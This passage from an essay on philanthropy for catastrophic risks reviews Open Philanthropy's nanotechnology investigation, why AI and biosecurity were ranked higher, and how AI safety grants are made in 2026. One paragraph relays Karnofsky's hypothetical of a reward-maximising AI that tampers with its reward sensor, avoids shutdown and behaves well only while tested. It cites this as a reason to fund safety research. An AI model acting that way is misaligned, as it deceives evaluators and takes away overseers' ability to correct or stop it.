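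He consulted five people. Eric Drexler had popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and Chris Phoenix had co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small nonprofit. Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty were physics professors who doubted parts of Drexler's programme. Adam Marblestone worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and advised Open Philanthropy on science.

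Beckstead found no scientific consensus on feasibility and did not try to settle the technical dispute. A 2006 report from the US National Academy of Sciences had identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but its committee did not trust them to predict what future systems could do. Britain's Royal Society had dismissed the idea in 2004, although Beckstead suspected its criticism applied to an earlier and looser version. His interviewees generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle. Moriarty expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. Jones doubted that anyone could get from soft machines made of biological molecules to the hard, dry factories Drexler envisioned.

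Drexler and Phoenix said that a version powerful enough to be dangerous might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three thought it was further away. That decade has now passed, and Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, describe a technology still in its early stages, with applications scattered across specialised fields. This is only weak evidence against Drexler and Phoenix's forecast, because it depended on a concerted effort that does not seem to have happened.

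The main danger was rapid weapons production. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed production systems that could double their capital stock in less than 10,000 seconds (under three hours). At that rate, one factory could become about 400 in a day. A country with a small lead might outproduce its rivals before they could respond, and a terrorist group might make weapons cheaply in bulk. Beckstead guessed that new kinds of drones and easily made centrifuges for enriching uranium would be among the most worrying products. He gave less weight to "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying machines consume the biosphere. Drexler said it could not happen by accident, and he and Phoenix both expected other dangers to come first.

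Beckstead ended with ten open questions and did not call for a programme. The subject was neglected. The Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 in 2013, and the related Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. The US government's nanotechnology initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion, but nobody was making a focused effort to develop molecular manufacturing. The subject was also hard to make progress on. Policy research seemed premature while experts disagreed about whether the technology could exist, and Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making it safer. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field, but a larger field might also bring the danger sooner. Beckstead wanted to weigh that possibility before anyone paid to speed up development.

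Waiting also seemed to carry little risk, because the interviewees thought that a close observer was extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities unless a government developed the technology in secret. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, makes a similar case. It names the founding of commercial research companies as a likely warning sign, and adds that clumsy early work could put others off the subject.

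Open Philanthropy ranked its causes in early 2015, after finishing this investigation but before publishing it. Staff gave two general reasons for ranking a cause low, either that a massive disruption within the century was highly unlikely or that they had not found as much useful work that others were not already doing. They did not say which reason applied to molecular manufacturing, but Beckstead's findings fit the second better because he left the probability open.

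### Why biosecurity and AI came out ahead

Biosecurity had an advantage over nanotechnology because natural pandemics were already a threat. Better preparation could help against the next influenza pandemic as well as a future engineered virus, and some of the benefits would be visible soon enough for a donor to check. Staff saw a risk that short-term work would crowd out the long-term purpose, but they still made biosecurity their top priority and looked for a full-time specialist to run it.

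AI was much more comparable to nanotechnology. In June 2014 Berger put it third on his list. Most academic AI researchers did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems, and he was inclined to defer to them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, added a note disagreeing. He thought the stakes justified work even if it had a fairly low chance of making a difference.

The Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 moved Open Philanthropy towards Karnofsky's view. Open Philanthropy had paused its own investigation to wait for the conference, and sent two people. Afterwards, a wide range of experts supported research on AI's risks in an open letter, and Elon Musk committed $10 million to such research. Open Philanthropy's staff called the conference "a major update". Beckstead's list of options for nanotechnology also included a donor-funded meeting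 to build expert agreement, but for AI the Future of Life Institute had already held one.

Karnofsky made the full case a year later in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. His biggest reservation had been tractability, because he had assumed that such systems would work so differently from existing ones that research done beforehand would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because of the shorter timescale and partly because researchers had shown him problems they could already work on.

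One of his examples is a system that learns by maximising a reward signal, such as a program that learns a video game by trying to raise its score. A more capable system with access to the real world might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, then avoid being switched off to keep the reward coming. It might behave well in every test and do this only after release. Researchers can look for designs that avoid the problem before anyone builds such a system. Drexler had no comparable list of problems for molecular manufacturing.

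The AI investigation was also more thorough. Karnofsky's team asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers outside its existing circle and got 25, making a particular effort to find sceptics. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

Even so, Open Philanthropy treated AI and nanotechnology somewhat differently. Karnofsky admitted that few AI safety projects were ready for a grant, but argued that patient funding could help a new field grow. The same argument could apply to nanotechnology. A better reason for the difference is that funding nanotechnology researchers was more likely to speed up the technology itself. A large industry was already building AI, so a few dozen people working on safety would probably not speed it up much. Molecular manufacturing had hardly any industry, and many of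 the people a donor could have funded would have been trying to build the technology.

### Speeding up protective technologies

One of Beckstead's ten questions was whether a donor could speed up another technology, such as a defence against weapons made by molecular factories, to offset the danger. Bostrom proposed this approach, called differential technology development, in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He doubted that anyone could suppress a useful technology permanently, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrived. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying the means of biological warfare.

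Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and an effective defence in 25, and each year between the two carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk over those five years is about 5%. A grant that brings the defence forward by three years cuts the risk to about 2% without delaying the dangerous technology. If a grant brings both forward by three years, the risk is unchanged because the gap is still five years.

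This reasoning gives funders a motive to support a technology as well as study its risks. The Foresight Institute has promoted nanotechnology and prepared for its dangers since it opened, and Coefficient now invests in biosecurity companies. Drexler suggested to Beckstead that designers could build molecular factories able to make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. Paying for that design work would also help develop the factories. Tuna sees safety work as good for AI itself. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, she compares AI to nuclear power, which she thinks the US regulated almost out of existence after early accidents that more thoughtful rules might have prevented.

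Vitalik Buterin gave the idea a more political form in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", short for defensive accelerationism, though he said the "d" could also stand for "decentralised" or "differential". He wanted faster progress on technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, including clean indoor air, early detection of disease, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true. He also wanted defences that would work without a central authority deciding who could be trusted with power. Here he went further than Bostrom, whose approach is compatible with strict central control. Buterin's complaint that the Future of Life Institute turned from technical work to political campaigns fits the same outlook.

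A donor who follows either version has to know in advance which technologies are protective. This is easy to judge for air filters. It is harder for virus research, since Australian work on a contraceptive produced a lethal strain of mousepox. It is harder still for the $30 million that Good Ventures gave OpenAI in 2017. Forbes India describes OpenAI in those years as focused on safety, but it later became one of the companies advancing AI fastest. The grant was protective only if the influence it gave Open Philanthropy did more good than any added speed did harm.

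### How much rests on guesswork

Critics can object that all of this depends on guesses about tiny probabilities, and that people tend to guess high for subjects they already know. The funders have conceded much of this. Berger wrote in 2014 that his team sometimes looked into a cause because someone in its network had suggested it, and that most people he could find who compared catastrophic risks had ties to effective altruism. In 2016, Karnofsky worried about being in an "echo chamber" and acknowledged, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, that this kind of philanthropy relies on many judgement calls.

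The nanotechnology case is some evidence against the charge of favouritism. Beckstead had worked with Drexler at the Future of Humanity Institute, and disclosed it. He was still a fellow there when he interviewed Phoenix, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*. He relied heavily on Drexler's views because so few others had worked on the subject. If familiarity were enough to win funding, molecular manufacturing should have received it. Familiarity probably had more influence on which risks funders investigated at all, and they would not have considered a risk that nobody in the network had thought of.

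The complaint about tiny probabilities does not apply to Karnofsky's 10% estimate for transformative AI. He held that figure with "moderate robustness" and was highly confident only of 1%, which allows for a tenfold difference in the value of the work. But what matters to a donor is the chance that a particular grant prevents a catastrophe, which could be tiny and which he did not estimate.

Funders can start with small grants. Open Philanthropy kept the option of making them after light investigation, and reserved the term "big bet" for a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million. A funder can learn from small grants whether capable people want to work on a problem and whether they produce anything useful. This partly helps the funder estimate how tractable the problem is, but it provides almost no evidence about how likely the catastrophe is.

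Another approach is worldview diversification. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky proposed putting substantial money behind each worldview he found plausible, instead of giving everything to the one that looked best. By "worldview" he meant a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. His comparison of malaria nets with campaigns for caged hens shows how much can depend on such beliefs. Nets bought a year of human life for about $100, and the campaigns bought the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. The campaigns are therefore 10,000 times better if the two are valued equally, but worthless if hens do not matter.

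He argued that spreading money across worldviews could do more good in expectation than concentrating it on the best one, because money has diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as AI safety, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. For example, a donor might have ten equal portions of money and ten worldviews, where one portion does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Spreading the money evenly would do 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting it all into the best worldview would do 2 × 5 = 10.

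The result reverses if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the rest. Bostrom's calculation with 10<sup>16</sup> future lives implies a far larger ratio, so a donor who trusts it should not diversify for this reason. Karnofsky accepted that his argument fails when one option is better by orders of magnitude, but he did not trust such estimates enough to let them decide everything, and the plausible worldviews seemed roughly comparable to him. He also asked what people with different values would agree to before they knew which of them would be rich. They might well agree that whoever became rich should give something to everyone's favourite causes, since on Karnofsky's figures that person would lose at most half of the good they cared about.

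By January 2018, Open Philanthropy had a rough plan for dividing its money. Causes chosen for their effect on the long-term future would probably get at least half, and about 10% would go to straightforward charity such as GiveWell's recommendations. The donors would make the final decision. Splitting the money this way limits the damage if concern for the distant future turns out to be a mistake. It does not help Open Philanthropy choose between AI and nanotechnology, because both would be funded from the same share and the same staff make the same kind of guesses about each.

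### Priorities in 2026

Coefficient still divides its funding among several worldviews. Global health has received the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving so far, and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announces a further commitment from Coefficient. According to Smith, Coefficient is on course to give away about $2 billion in 2026. Berger still uses neglectedness as a reason to turn causes down. When Smith asked why Coefficient did not do more for American democracy, he said this was partly because other causes had less support.

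By that standard, AI safety should be losing some of its appeal. On Manifund's figures, funding more than triples between 2025 and 2026. If nothing else had changed, a further dollar would now do less than a third as much good as it did a year earlier. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, so more money may be coming. Coefficient is expanding anyway, and its *Project Tailwind* publicly invites founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) argues that faster progress in AI has raised the stakes and that earlier investment in staff and research has turned up more good opportunities. He thinks these gains in importance and tractability have made up for the loss of neglectedness.

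Berger also told Smith that the early bets on AI now "look quite prescient". Karnofsky was right that AI could advance quickly, and he said so when few large donors believed it. But one correct prediction does not show that the method is reliable, or how much the grants reduced the danger.

It is unclear whether any large funder has returned to nanotechnology. The OpenAI Foundation's three main programmes do not include it, and Beckstead's study remains on Coefficient's website under a note that some of its content may be outdated. The study's advice that waiting was safe most needs another look. Beckstead's interviewees assumed that observers would notice signs of the technology before it arrived, and they were thinking of research done at a human pace. If AI systems can shorten years of work in chemistry and molecular design to months, the warning could come too late to build a field of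 safety researchers from almost nothing. Asking a new group of chemists and physicists how much warning to expect would cost very little.

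## How individual grants are chosen

After settling on a cause such as AI safety or biosecurity, funders use four main methods to choose whom to fund. Staff can seek out people themselves, or they can publish a request for proposals and judge the responses. A funder can also give a trusted person a budget and let that person decide alone. In the S-process, several evaluators state how much they value each applicant, and software combines their views. Decision times can range from five days to eight months, largely because the methods need different numbers of people to look at an application.

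Most of the figures below come from Manifund's bulletin of November 2026.

| Method | Example | Who decides | Time to a decision | Size of grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by staff | Coefficient Giving | Programme staff | Not published | $12,000 to $160m |
| Request for proposals | Schmidt Sciences and partners, on systems of several AI agents | The funders | Due in autumn after an August deadline | Up to $1m |
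| Regranting | Manifund | One regrantor | Days | Up to $500,000 |
| Rapid grants | BlueDot Impact | Staff | 5 days on average | Up to $20,000 |
| S-process | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Twelve evaluators and the donors | Six to eight months | $16,000 to $2.0m in 2025 |

### Grants that staff seek out

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, so most of the money for AI safety moves this way. Its two funds that cover AI and other catastrophic risks listed 232 grants for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. Manifund estimates that 75 of Coefficient's staff work on AI safety. That is about three grants a year each, so they have time to interview applicants, check budgets and follow what happens afterwards. Manifund funded 144 projects in 2025, averaging $41,000, with about two staff, but it left most of the judging to donors and regrantors.

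Longview works in a similar way for the donors it advises. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview occasionally publishes a request for proposals, but had none open on 1 November 2026. Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests. Macroscopic makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million and does not reply to most emailed proposals.

This method's weakness is that staff cannot fund people they have never heard of. A researcher outside their circle has nowhere to apply and gets no rejection to learn from. Outsiders also cannot count the good projects that staff missed, so a funder can keep missing good projects for years without noticing.

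Anyone can submit an idea to Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for founders. Funding runs from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for expansion. Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated. Staff still decide which founders to back, but they no longer have to meet them first.

### Requests for proposals

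In a request for proposals, the funder sets a subject, a deadline and a range of grant sizes before anyone applies, then compares all the proposals it receives. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI grant competition was an early example. Coefficient has open requests for training programmes, events and similar work, and promises decisions within three months. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes several requests from an association of AI companies, on subjects including biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. Eleven grantees shared more than $5 million, an average of nearly half a million dollars each.

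With a call for proposals, applicants can see the rules beforehand, and reviewers can compare similar projects. But the funder has to know what it wants before reading any proposals. A researcher with a better idea on another subject must wait for a different call or change the idea to fit. Universities also have an advantage, since they employ people to write proposals and manage awards. The data company Mercor goes further and restricts its $5 million safety fund to institutions in the United States or Britain.

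Delays are common too. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May 2026. It planned to choose recipients in the summer but had announced none by 1 November. A university laboratory with salaried staff can usually survive the wait, but a researcher living on savings may have taken another job by then.

### Regranting and rapid grants

Regranting lets one person fund a project without a committee, even after a single conversation. On Manifund, applicants post their proposals publicly, and individual regrantors decide which to fund. The platform distributed $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026. One of its regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch, leads the $500,000 Falcon Fund, which aims to decide within about a week and mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000.

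The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund relies largely on one person's judgement. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. It has roughly one full-time member of staff and no open application process. Manifund puts its 2025 giving at about $15 million.

BlueDot's rapid grants are much smaller, and its own staff decide on them. The application form takes about 15 minutes, and applicants hear back after five days on average. By 1 November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,181 of these grants, worth $3.5 million, or about $3,000 each. It had also made 95 grants to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, who waited 12 days on average. These grants averaged about $59,000 and made up 62% of the total for both kinds of grant. Coefficient handed its own programme for such people to BlueDot in September 2026, presumably because a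 large grantmaker's procedures cost too much for a $20,000 grant.

Fast decisions matter most to applicants without an institution behind them, but when one person makes those decisions, that person's blind spots or friendships can directly affect who gets funded. In *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, a regrantor whom a private donor brought onto Lightcone Commons sets out personal criteria covering kinds of theory, styles of field-building and grants to friends or past collaborators. Publishing such criteria lets donors decide whether they share the regrantor's outlook before they give money, but applicants can get a second opinion only if several regrantors with different views have budgets.

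### How the S-process works

The S-process (the "S" stands for "simulation") is meant to preserve regrantors' independence while having them compare the same applicants. Tallinn devised it with the AI researcher Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*.

An application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund normally enters a round by winning a speculation grant, a quick advance that one trusted person can approve. About 40 people, whom the fund calls speculators, each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants. The fund says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. The share among all applicants is lower, because most applications that fail to win a speculation grant never reach the evaluators.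 Evaluators can add an application that no speculator backed, but rarely do.

The evaluators then read the applications. For each one they consider, they draw a curve showing how much good a further dollar would do, given what the applicant has already received. They set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between. An organisation that urgently needs $50,000 and could do little with more gets a curve that starts high and drops fast. The evaluators discuss the applicants in a series of meetings and revise their curves.

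The donor also draws a curve for each evaluator, showing how much the donor values letting that evaluator direct each additional dollar. A donor who trusts one evaluator most might let her direct the first share of the money, then start dividing the rest among the evaluators once her best ideas are funded.

The software combines the two sets of curves. The evaluators take turns, and at each turn an evaluator's share goes to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that evaluator's curves. Everyone can change a curve and see how the grants would change. In the 2025 round, the donor could also make final adjustments (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025).

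### An example with $300,000

Suppose a donor has $300,000 and two evaluators, Ruth and Omar. The applicants are a policy group, a laboratory and a theorist who works alone. To keep the arithmetic short, this example divides the money into five blocks of $60,000 instead of using smooth curves.

The donor values Ruth's first block at 10 points per dollar and Omar's at 8. Each person's later blocks are worth two points less per dollar than the one before. The five most valuable blocks are therefore Ruth's first three, at 10, 8 and 6 points, and Omar's first two, at 8 and 6, so Ruth directs $180,000 and Omar directs $120,000.

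The evaluators give these values per dollar to each applicant's first, second and third $60,000:

| Applicant | Ruth | Omar | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy group | 10, 8, 7 | 5, 4, 3 | 7.5, 6, 5 |
| Laboratory | 9, 5, 2 | 8, 5, 1 | 8.5, 5, 1.5 |
| Theorist | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 2 | 4.5, 3.5, 1 |

The allocation then runs as follows:

1. Ruth gives her first block to the policy group (10).
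2. Ruth gives her second block to the laboratory, because its first $60,000 is worth 9 to her and the policy group's second is worth 8.
3. Omar gives his first block to the theorist (9).
4. Ruth gives her last block to the policy group (8).
5. Omar gives his last block to the theorist (7). He would have preferred the laboratory's first $60,000, which he valued at 8, but Ruth has already paid for it, and its second is worth only 5 to him.

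The policy group ends with $120,000, the laboratory with $60,000 and the theorist with $120,000.

A committee that averaged the scores would have given the theorist nothing. The five highest averages are 8.5, 7.5, 6, 5 and 5, and funding those would give $180,000 to the policy group and $120,000 to the laboratory. The theorist's best average is 4.5. Giving Ruth's scores more weight than Omar's, because the donor trusts her more, would put the theorist even further behind. Under the S-process, Omar's enthusiasm is enough to get the theorist funded, although Ruth thinks the work is worthless.

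The fund intends this. The method is meant to favour projects that "at least one recommender is excited to fund" over projects that please everyone, according to a summary of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. ("Recommender" is the fund's word for an evaluator.)

The example also shows how an evaluator could cheat. If Ruth scores the laboratory's first $60,000 at 6 instead of 9, all three of her blocks go to the policy group, and Omar pays for the laboratory with his second block. Ruth gets everything she wanted, at the theorist's expense. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), by an evaluator who has taken part in four of the fund's rounds, concedes that people can game the system somewhat but argues that doing so would be obvious. That is probably true of crude attempts, since evaluators discuss their reasons, but a drop from 9 to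 6 would be harder to spot. The method works partly because the evaluators know each other and expect to be asked back.

Enthusiasts did make a difference in the 2025 round, which had twelve evaluators divided into three groups, or tracks. Of its 88 grants, 30 got all their money from one track and none from the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's curves. These 30 grants were mostly small and came to about $4.5 million, or 13% of the total. Not all of them were controversial. An evaluator may like a project but leave it to a colleague who is already paying for it, as Omar did with the laboratory.

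The simulated average instead favours organisations with moderate support from several sides. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 that went to FAR AI, a research organisation with this kind of support. In effect, the fund gives most of its money to organisations with enthusiastic backers and a smaller part to those with broad agreement behind them.

Since 2025, applicants have been able to take some of their money as a matching pledge, which the donor pays only if other people give too. The software raises the scores of applicants who agree, because it counts the outside money that the pledge should attract. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025. They may help an organisation find other donors, but they favour organisations that are already good at fundraising.

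### The 2026 round

The fund opened its 2026 main round with Tallinn as the only donor and an estimated total of $14 million to $28 million. Moskovitz then joined as a second donor. Applications closed on 22 April, and the fund published its recommendations on 30 September. After later revisions, the total was $63.13 million for 115 grants to 114 organisations, more than twice the top of the estimate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that every round from late 2022 to 2024 also exceeded its estimate, or the top of the range if the estimate was a range.

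A budget can grow this late because the evaluators' curves already show where further money would go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses these curves to advertise unfunded opportunities to other donors, as in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). But an evaluator who expects a small round may not have thought hard about the value of giving an applicant a fifth $100,000.

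| Source of the recommendation | Planned budget | Recommended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six evaluators) | $10m to $20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track (three evaluators) | $2m to $4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track (three evaluators) | $2m to $4m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none stated | $10.40m |

The Freedom Track is for work against concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track is for uses of AI that help people with little power. Every evaluator can support any eligible application, so the track names describe the evaluators' special interests better than they describe the grants. In 2025 the Freedom evaluators recommended $13.99 million, while applications that aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million.

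Each Freedom evaluator directed about $10.4 million on average, compared with $2.2 million for each Main Track evaluator. The donors' curves determine how much each evaluator directs, so Tallinn and Moskovitz must have greatly trusted at least one of the Freedom evaluators. An applicant's chances depended heavily on three people's opinions, and a different three might have produced a very different list of grants.

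The evaluators were also short of time. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, they faced more than 200 applications even after a first filter, and the fund expected each evaluator to spend 30 hours on the round, or nine minutes per application, including meetings. Its author had consistently spent more than the expected hours on the fund's rounds, sometimes several times more, and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down". In comments on the launch post for *Lightcone Commons*, someone familiar with the rules explained that evaluators must skim every application but evaluate only a selection in depth. The fund had also added AI tools, including one that checks evaluators' notes against seven features of notes that had proved useful before.

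The worst dispute was about who could stop a grant. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that administers the rounds, did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate on AI. On 9 September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". Some applications that evaluators had wanted to fund did not go through.

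The S-process makes such a clash likely. In the example above, Ruth can decline to support the theorist, but she cannot take away the money Omar allocates, even if she thinks the work is dangerous rather than merely useless. Only someone outside the turn-taking can do that. The donors always had this power. When the administrators used it too, evaluators who had spent weeks on their choices found that those choices had to pass another test. Refusing to fund people who advocate violence is easy to defend and fairly easy to apply. Deciding what will coarsen a debate is much more a matter of taste, and a blunt critic of AI companies could reasonably worry about being refused on those grounds.

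The company also formed an Advisory Organizations Panel of nine outside groups and asked them for positive or negative opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, with the option to abstain. The company says that the panel has no power to decide, and that it was wrong to suggest in earlier messages that the panel could approve or veto grants. Only four members have been named publicly: the Center for AI Safety, the university centre CHAI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Three of them were recommended for money in the fund's 2025 round, with $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, $919,000 for FAR AI and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. These groups know the field well, but they may compete for the same donors as the organisations they were advising on.

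On 3 October, three days after publishing the results, the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher whom it had also supported in 2025. It cited public statements by him that it found "contrary to the values of SFF". He keeps the speculation grant already paid, but the donors will not pay the rest. By 15 October the round's total was $1.45 million lower than first announced, probably in part because of this withdrawal. The fund warns that more details may change.

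Three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, were still undecided on 1 November. Each has $2 million to $4 million and its own evaluators. The fund expects to announce the results by the end of the month.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to make the S-process faster and open it to more donors. The launch post, Habryka (2026), *Lightcone Commons*, invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join. Donors can follow evaluators, choose projects themselves or bring their own evaluators. Habryka suggests about 10 hours of reading to find an evaluator to trust, and 50 hours to pick projects directly.

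Under Habryka's rule, participants rank projects by the value of the next dollar, as in the S-process, but when two want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. In the earlier example, Ruth and Omar both wanted the laboratory to have its first $60,000, and Ruth paid all of it. Under this rule, she would pay $36,000 and Omar $24,000. Ruth's savings would go to the policy group, which would end with $144,000, while the theorist would drop to $96,000. Splitting the cost also makes cheating less profitable, because Ruth would save $36,000 instead of $60,000 by hiding her interest in the laboratory.

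Lightcone Commons drops several of the fund's rules. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their subject, and applicants do not need a speculation grant first. Individuals can apply without finding a charity to receive the money for them. The application has four required sections. Some invited people can also make immediate grants from a separate budget. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from that round goes back into the budget. Because grantors lose money only on projects that the round turns down, they have good reason to choose projects they expect the evaluators to like and little reason to look for ones the evaluators would overlook.

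Nobody on the platform can veto another donor's grant. Habryka's organisation can refuse to handle a payment, but the donor can then send the money another way. Because each donor is responsible for his or her own choices, this arrangement avoids the Survival and Flourishing Fund's dispute over who may block a grant. It offers no protection if one donor pays for something the others consider harmful.

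Evaluators earn 2% of the money given on their recommendation, and the platform charges another 3%, with discounts for large donors. At the full rate, an evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000. Habryka's earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, paid its evaluators a flat $20,000 each. A percentage fee rewards evaluators whom donors trust and might attract better ones. It also rewards them for persuading donors to give more, and they earn nothing if they conclude that donors should wait.

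Habryka expected the first round to total $15 million to $25 million, but by November the site's estimate was about $45 million. Results were due around 23 October. The platform had not published a list of grants by 1 November, although the forecasting site Manifold Markets announced that day that it would receive $275,000. Habryka originally planned a round every three months but now aims for one a month. He hopes to cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks.

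This would be much faster than the S-process, which takes six to eight months. Lightspeed Grants is some evidence that he can attract money. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* announced a budget of $5 million in 2023, and the programme went on to organise $9.62 million in grants. Monthly rounds would be harder to sustain, because the same fifteen or so evaluators would have to read applications all year. Several already judge applications elsewhere, so an applicant rejected by one funder may have the same evaluator at another. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz were evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, and Caleb Parikh runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, one of the donors to Lightcone's first round.

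### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

For years, people with small projects usually applied first to the Long-Term Future Fund. It started in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its part-time managers used public donations to make 100 to 200 grants a year, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. The fund paid out $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but in 2025 it recorded only 20 grants, totaling $1.2 million.

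The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026. Its managers explained in *Closing the LTFF* that they were stepping back, and that they thought it right to close the fund rather than pass it to others because donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money well. According to Manifund, they also blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics. These applicants benefit most from a flexible fund, but they also create the most legal work for a charity. Of the $3.7 million left, about $2.8 million was for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons.

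The other $0.9 million started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, under a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. The fund promises money that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists the same usual range of $10,000 to $150,000. The expected wait for applicants is six to eight weeks, but it may be longer, according to the form. By 1 November the new fund had not published any grants.

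Donors cannot assume that the successor will choose grants as well as the old fund did. Giving What We Can, a charity that recommends funds to ordinary donors, decided that its evaluation of the old fund did not apply to the new one because the team and scope had changed (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*). Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, so small donors have lost two established ways to leave the choice to specialists. Lightcone Commons does not suit a donor with $500 to give, because it expects its donors to consider distributing at least $50,000 in a round.

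### Speed and variety against consistency

Whether one enthusiast should be able to fund a project depends on why evaluators disagree. If their disagreements are mostly error, averaging their scores is much safer. If twelve people score a project and each is typically 3 points too high or too low, independently of the others, their average will typically be off by about 0.9 points (3/√12). The most enthusiastic of the twelve, however, will overrate the project by about 5 points on average, so a method that looks for enthusiasm will also pick up many overestimates.

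Research on scientific grants suggests that error in choosing them is a serious problem. In a 2018 experiment, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found essentially no agreement about which were better. The institutes had eventually funded all 25, and reviewers would probably have agreed more if the set had included bad applications. Still, most disputes in a grant round are about applicants near the middle, where such disagreement matters most. There is no obvious reason to expect more agreement about AI safety, which has fewer settled standards than medicine.

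But evaluators also disagree because some know more than others. Omar may understand the theorist's field when Ruth does not, and averaging their scores then dilutes the only informed opinion. The S-process partly protects against careless enthusiasm, since an evaluator who backs a bad project has less money left for good ones, and the donor can give that evaluator less influence next time. Enthusiasm is also a better guide if a few grants do most of the good, because missing one of those would be worse than funding several failures. This case for trusting enthusiasm fails for projects that could do serious harm, such as research that makes a pathogen easier to build. For those, a single sceptic with good reasons should be able to stop the grant.

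A slow decision can involve less scrutiny of each proposal than a quick one. Evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round were each expected to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, while a regrantor with one proposal can spend an afternoon on it. Much of the delay in a large round comes from collecting everyone's opinions. The fund has largely accepted this by expanding its speculation grants, which individuals decide quickly. The speculators' combined budgets have grown from $4 million to about $20 million, making these grants a large part of a process designed for group deliberation.

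Accountability varies just as much within the fast methods. Anyone can read a proposal on Manifund, while the Tactical Opportunities Fund does not publish individual records for most of its grants. Manifund's database itemises only 9% of that fund's estimated giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes every recommendation by track, but some evaluators remain anonymous and the public cannot see who supported what. Anonymity lets evaluators be frank about people they will meet again, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an evaluator's successes reflect judgement or luck, or to notice that someone keeps supporting friends.

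Funders should usually decide on a $3,000 grant quickly, because a committee's time could cost more than a mistaken grant. A $1 million grant can justify a second independent opinion and a few weeks' delay. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could measure how much chance affects its larger grants by giving two groups of evaluators the same 40 applications and comparing their scores before the groups talk to each other. Two groups of three, working the usual 30 hours per person, would need 180 hours in total, which is little for a fund that distributed more than $60 million this year.

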